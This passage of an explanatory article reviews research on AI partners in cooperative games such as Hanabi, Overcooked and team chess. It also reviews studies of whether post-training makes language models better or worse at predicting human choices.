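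Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and they have a limited supply of hints for telling each other their cards' colours or numbers. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Good teams agree on what a hint implies beyond its literal meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention self-taught programs that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a meaning no person would guess.

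Jacob and colleagues tested anchored search in two-player Hanabi, with a copy of the program in each seat:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 19.7 |
| Both search, no anchor | 20.0 |
| Both search, λ = 0.5 | 23.7 |
| Both search, λ = 10 | 22.0 |

Each player's search assumed that its partner was still following the imitation policy. Without an anchor, both players departed from that policy, so the assumption was false and the search gained almost nothing. When only one player searched without an anchor, the assumption held and the pair scored 22.8. The anchor therefore helped by keeping the players predictable to each other. The search without an anchor predicted 25% of human moves correctly, compared with 64% for the imitation policy. At λ = 10, the search matched the imitation policy's accuracy.

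Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, then tested the approach with people. They used anchored search to build a model of human players at several skill levels, then trained a program to partner well with that model, with a penalty for unusual moves. The program also searched during play to catch severe mistakes. They trained a simpler baseline program to partner with a plain imitation policy. Each of 56 testers played one game with each of three unfamiliar partners, the two programs and a human expert.

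| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With the full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The averages are low partly because a team that makes three wrong plays scores zero. Both programs did better overall than the human experts, but the standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the lead is uncertain. In the last row, experts scored far more with each other than with either program, probably because they share a few well-known sets of conventions. The same experts did poorly with beginners, who don't know those conventions. Skilled people evidently have the same problem as self-taught programs when their partners come from outside their group.

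Hu and colleagues also had experts play repeated games with both programs. The full program averaged 22.2 points and the baseline 21.2. This difference suggests an advantage but could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

People can also learn the program's convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Hanabi programs trained to follow strategy instructions written in plain language. When people knew the instructions, they coordinated with the programs much more effectively.

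### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve as many dishes as they can. The researchers compared programs trained only alongside other programs with one trained alongside a model that imitates human players.

The self-play programs scored very highly with copies of themselves and much worse with a separate imitation model that stood in for a person. Some had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, where the cooks walk around a ring, they played as if everyone would go in one direction and kept colliding with partners who went the other way.

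In a study with 60 people, the program trained with the human model did better than the others in three of five kitchens and about equally well in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play programs' habits, which the stand-in model could not do. The self-play programs also predicted their human partners' actions poorly, as measured by cross-entropy.

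A human model can also help less directly. A program that trains with an erratic partner meets more varied situations and may become more robust, even if real people don't behave like that partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results but could not rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) later gave the idea some support. It tested CoMeDi, a program built to cope with many conventions, in the ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi was the only program there that scored higher on average with people than an expert human partner did.

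A program trained with varied partners can still play badly with people whose preferences those partners didn't cover. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program whose varied training partners all tried to score well by making onion soup. When a person preferred tomatoes, the program kept adding onions and produced worthless mixed soups.

### Is the strongest chess engine the best partner?

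Chess becomes partly cooperative when two players share a side. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies two such formats. Both pair a strong "senior" program with a weak "junior", the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it. In "hand and brain", the senior names a type of piece and the junior chooses a move for a piece of that type.

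The opposing team had the same kind of junior and a version of Leela rated about 3050 as its senior. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela:

- Expector considers who might make the next two moves, uses Maia to predict the juniors' choices, and picks the move with the best average result. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its partner might make with each piece.
- Tree adds MCTS to Maia.
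- Attuned is Leela with further training on games in which Leela and Maia share a side.

| Senior | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The last column is for the tag-team versions. Leela was by far the strongest program in ordinary chess, but it was a worse partner than all three alternatives. Maia did very badly as a senior, so weakness alone was not an advantage. The best partners could both play strong chess and allow for a weak player's moves.

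In the tag-team games, Expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its junior's moves lost an average of only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior, an improvement four times as large as Expector's own extra loss.

Much of that gain came from setting traps for the opposing junior. A version of Expector that aimed only to trick the other team's Maia scored 62.5%, while one that aimed only to help its own Maia scored 57.0%. Predicting weak players can therefore also help a program in ordinary competition, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, although a program that already beats everyone has little to gain from it.

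The advantage depended on predicting the right partner. When the juniors were Maia 1900 instead, the Expector designed for Maia 1100 scored 53.0%, and Tree fell to 41.5%. With a weakened Stockfish as the junior, Expector lost to Leela's team, scoring 44.0%. Hamade and colleagues used only programs as juniors, so they did not test how well their seniors would work with people.

### What strength means in each setting

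In a two-player zero-sum game, strength can mean the result that a program guarantees itself against the best possible opponent. A program can become stronger by this measure without learning anything about people. In Hanabi, Overcooked and tag-team chess, strength is the average score with a particular group of partners, so a program can be strong with one group and weak with another. In Diplomacy, strength depends on which six people the program plays with and whom they choose to support.

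Predicting people is part of playing well whenever their likely choices change which move is best, but the program doesn't have to play like a person. The Diplomacy imitation policy predicted human orders as well as any program Jacob and colleagues tested, yet it was one of the weaker players in their mixed pool. Diplodocus, Cicero and Expector all predict what other players will do, then depart more freely from human play when choosing their own moves. Move-matching accuracy measures whether a program would make the same move as a person in the same position, so it can understate how well such a program predicts the people it plays with.

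## Do language models become worse at predicting people as they improve?

Whether language models become worse at predicting people depends on how they improve. Among models trained only to continue human text, newer and larger ones have mostly predicted people's choices better. Further training to give correct or helpful answers often makes a model worse at predicting people, mainly where people disagree with each other or respond to what has already happened. Where most people give the same answer, this training tends to improve predictions.

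### The parallel with game programs

Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model through imitation learning on text. The network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in human writing, and training lowers the cross-entropy of its predictions, as it does for Maia. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it to imitate good example answers, then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer or on whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

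Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for KL divergence from the earlier model. As Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) note in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, the optimal model under this penalty multiplies the earlier model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the formula for anchored play, with reward in place of the chance of winning.

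The rule for anchored play should therefore apply too. Post-training should improve predictions while the model's answers earn less reward than people's answers, and worsen them after that. Suppose post-training multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by nine. If 90% of people choose A and the base model gives A a 60% probability, post-training raises that probability to 93%, and cross-entropy falls from 0.55 to 0.33. If people split evenly and the base model gives A a 50% probability, post-training raises it to 90%, and cross-entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

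For language models, researchers use benchmark scores in place of playing strength. Instead of move-matching accuracy, they mostly measure the probability a model gives to people's real responses, or how well its probabilities match the share of people who chose each answer.

### The same model before and after post-training

The measurement closest to move matching is how well a model predicts the next token of human text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned on human preferences. The tuned versions predicted consistently worse on nine text datasets, even on the kind of assistant conversations they were tuned for.

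The largest test on human choices is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). They collected transcripts of psychology experiments containing 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to show whether each is an English word. The model reads the instructions and the person's earlier responses, then predicts the next response.

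In nearly every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. Both gaps are modest, since even 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect. The gap grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in the newer Qwen3.5. But the base models improved from one generation to the next, so the wider gap doesn't mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

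Shapira and colleagues found a larger effect in games with several rounds. They tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed split of a sum of money that shrinks every round. For each pair, they recorded which model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions. They also tested the models on one-shot games and choices between lotteries.

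| Decisions | Pairs where the base model predicted better | Pairs where the tuned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of multi-round game | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues think that people stay closer to textbook solutions when they have no history to react to, and that in later rounds they retaliate, return favours and bluff. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The tuned models' predictions were also closer to that equilibrium than the base models' (0.41 against 0.28).

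The one-shot and multi-round tests used different people and different scoring, which could explain some of the reversal. But the bargaining results reverse within a single set of games. The tuned models also came out ahead in the first round of two other games, by margins small enough to be chance (39 to 33 and 30 to 23).

### A benchmark where tuned models do better

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable result for post-training. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets of survey questions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks. The models predicted what share of a group chose each answer. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every answer an equal share.

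Larger models scored higher, and above about 10 billion parameters the tuned models generally beat their base versions. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 13.3 to 27.6, although its base version was the best predictor of all in the tests by Binz and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tuned model, had the highest score at 40.8, compared with 15.9 for the best base model.

The effect of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as answers became more varied, and tuning lowered scores on the most divisive questions. This pattern follows from the rule for anchored play if the popular answers to questions with near-universal agreement also tend to earn high rewards.

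The two projects also had models predict different things. Binz and colleagues had them predict one person's next response from that person's earlier ones, while *SimBench* has them predict a group's answers to a single question. Hu and colleagues also read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to give percentages in their written answers. They had found that tuned models predict people much better this way, so some of the tuned models' advantage over base models may come from the method.

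### Is the problem less varied output?

Post-training could make a model worse at predicting people in three ways. The model could concentrate its probability on fewer answers and so miss the variety among people. It could give correct answers where people make mistakes. Or it could still be able to predict people but no longer do so by default.

Post-training reduces the variety of a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced two versions of one model through their training. The first step of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the version that reasons before answering and 38% in the other. Similarly, *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compared language models with people choosing between two jobs. As the wage gap grew,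 the share of people choosing the better-paid job rose smoothly, while the models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions. The models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their probabilities. Per 100 rounds, the large base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's own tuned version lost 50 more than it won. Post-training made the model play worse here, whereas self-play improves play in chess.

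These results don't show that the base model is more like a person, because people are bad at being random. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people often do. Like people, they also avoided repeating numbers in a sequence.

Binz and colleagues tested whether reduced variety could explain the whole decline. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, each model's first choice would stay the same and so would its accuracy. Accuracy fell, so some first choices must have changed for the worse. Hu and colleagues separated the effects statistically and estimated that reduced variety lowered tuned models' scores on *SimBench* by 1.7 points, while other effects of tuning raised them by 6.5.

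### Do correct answers replace human errors?

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five tuned models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. The textbook choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with it at 0.94 when the model reasoned step by step about what a person would choose.

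More capable models still predicted people better. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between the models' predictions and people's choices rose from 0.46 for the small Llama 3 to 0.64 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo overestimated people's rationality more but predicted their choices better, probably because the small Llama 3 made many errors of its own.

Reasoning also raised the large Llama 3's correlation with people's choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but it increased the mean squared error from 0.114 to 0.163. This can happen because the reasoning models gave a single all-or-nothing answer to each problem. If 65% of people choose a gamble, predicting 100% gives a squared error of 0.12, while predicting 50% gives only 0.02. The study therefore does not separate the effect of correct answers from that of reduced variety. It also includes no base models, so it cannot show what post-training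 changed.

*HumanDec* (2026) tests the effect of correct answers more directly by comparing models trained on the labels that people gave to pictures with models trained on the correct labels. The models trained on human labels predicted other people's choices better. In all 36 comparisons, they also better predicted which wrong category people chose when they made a mistake. So training on correct answers can leave out information about human errors, although this experiment involved neither text nor reinforcement learning.

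### Can the models still predict people when asked?

Asking for a prediction does not restore the lost accuracy in multi-round games. When Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, the base model was still better in 105 of 108 comparisons. Instructions to act selfishly, emotionally or naively also made little difference.

Li and colleagues trained both base and tuned models further on the kinds of text used in their tests, and the tuned models still predicted that text less well than the base models. Some of the ability to predict it therefore seems to be lost in tuning, or at least hard to recover.

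*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that, without further training, a base model was much worse than its tuned version at predicting what people type to chatbots. For the larger model tested, the base version had a perplexity of 98 and the tuned version 26. But when the researchers trained both versions on real users' messages, the one that started as a base model predicted them better. The base model's poor initial result may have come from the unfamiliar chat format.

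Other results suggest that tuned models keep more knowledge of people than their default answers show. The gain from stated percentages in *SimBench* is one example. In another, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

### Training a model on human choices

Further training can also improve predictions if its target is human behaviour. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a Llama model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. In the 2026 tests, this training improved predictions on tasks outside the training set by 0.28 standard deviations, twice the average loss from reasoning training. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training on survey answers reduced the distance between predicted and real distributions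 of opinion by 32% to 46% compared with the best earlier methods.

Centaur's critics mostly object to calling it a model of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without specifying the mechanism that produces it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can give the same outputs through very different processes. Even if both objections are right, they don't make Centaur's predictions less accurate.

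In *SimBench*, Centaur scored 8.5, better than its base model but well below the ordinary tuned version, which scored 16.6. Centaur kept the base model's advantage on questions that divide people, but improved less than the tuned version on questions where they agree.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

A chess program has one rating, while a language model can improve at mathematics without improving at anything else. Across eight models, *SimBench* scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning but only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Longer reasoning hardly changed the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0. Extra search similarly made little difference to Stockfish's accuracy at predicting human moves.

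Some psychology experiments have exact scores. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested seven open models on both doing such tasks and predicting the people who did them. In a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes, the model that sorted best predicted people worse than uniform guessing would. But it sorted only 32% of cards correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When every model instead gave its most likely answer each time, a model trained on human choices was best at both sorting and predicting.

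In a task with two options of uncertain value, the same model was best from the start at both predicting people and playing well. A version of Claude 5.5 predicted people better still, with a cross-entropy of 0.390, compared with 0.400 for a psychological model that Hou fitted to human data. But on two language tasks, the Claude model gave zero probability to answers that some people chose, which made its cross-entropy infinite.

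A negotiation experiment provides evidence against blaming reasoning for models' failure to behave like people. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five copies of a model bargain over a regulation. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement, whether or not the models reasoned before acting. Comparable real negotiations reach full consensus in about a third of cases. But no people played the same game, so the size of the error is unknown.

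Most language tasks also lack an equivalent of the player ratings that help Maia-3 predict different people. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, nationality, education and other details, but this changed predictions by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. These details may be much less useful for predicting a person's next response than a rating is for predicting a chess player's next move.

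School tests are a closer comparison, because pupils have measured levels of skill. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used language models to simulate pupils at four levels and estimate how hard maths questions are. The estimates correlated with the real difficulty at 0.75 to 0.82, and models that were weaker at maths mostly gave better estimates. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly found that models could not suppress what they knew when told to act as weak students.

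But a model can also be too weak, as the early versions of Leela were in chess. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that such a model makes errors unrelated to what real examinees find hard. Even the successful simulations in *Take Out Your Calculators* chose the same wrong answer as real pupils only 31% to 47% of the time, modestly better than chance. The simulations could estimate how often pupils would fail, but could not reliably predict which mistake a pupil would make, whereas Maia learned to predict players' specific mistakes from millions of recorded games.
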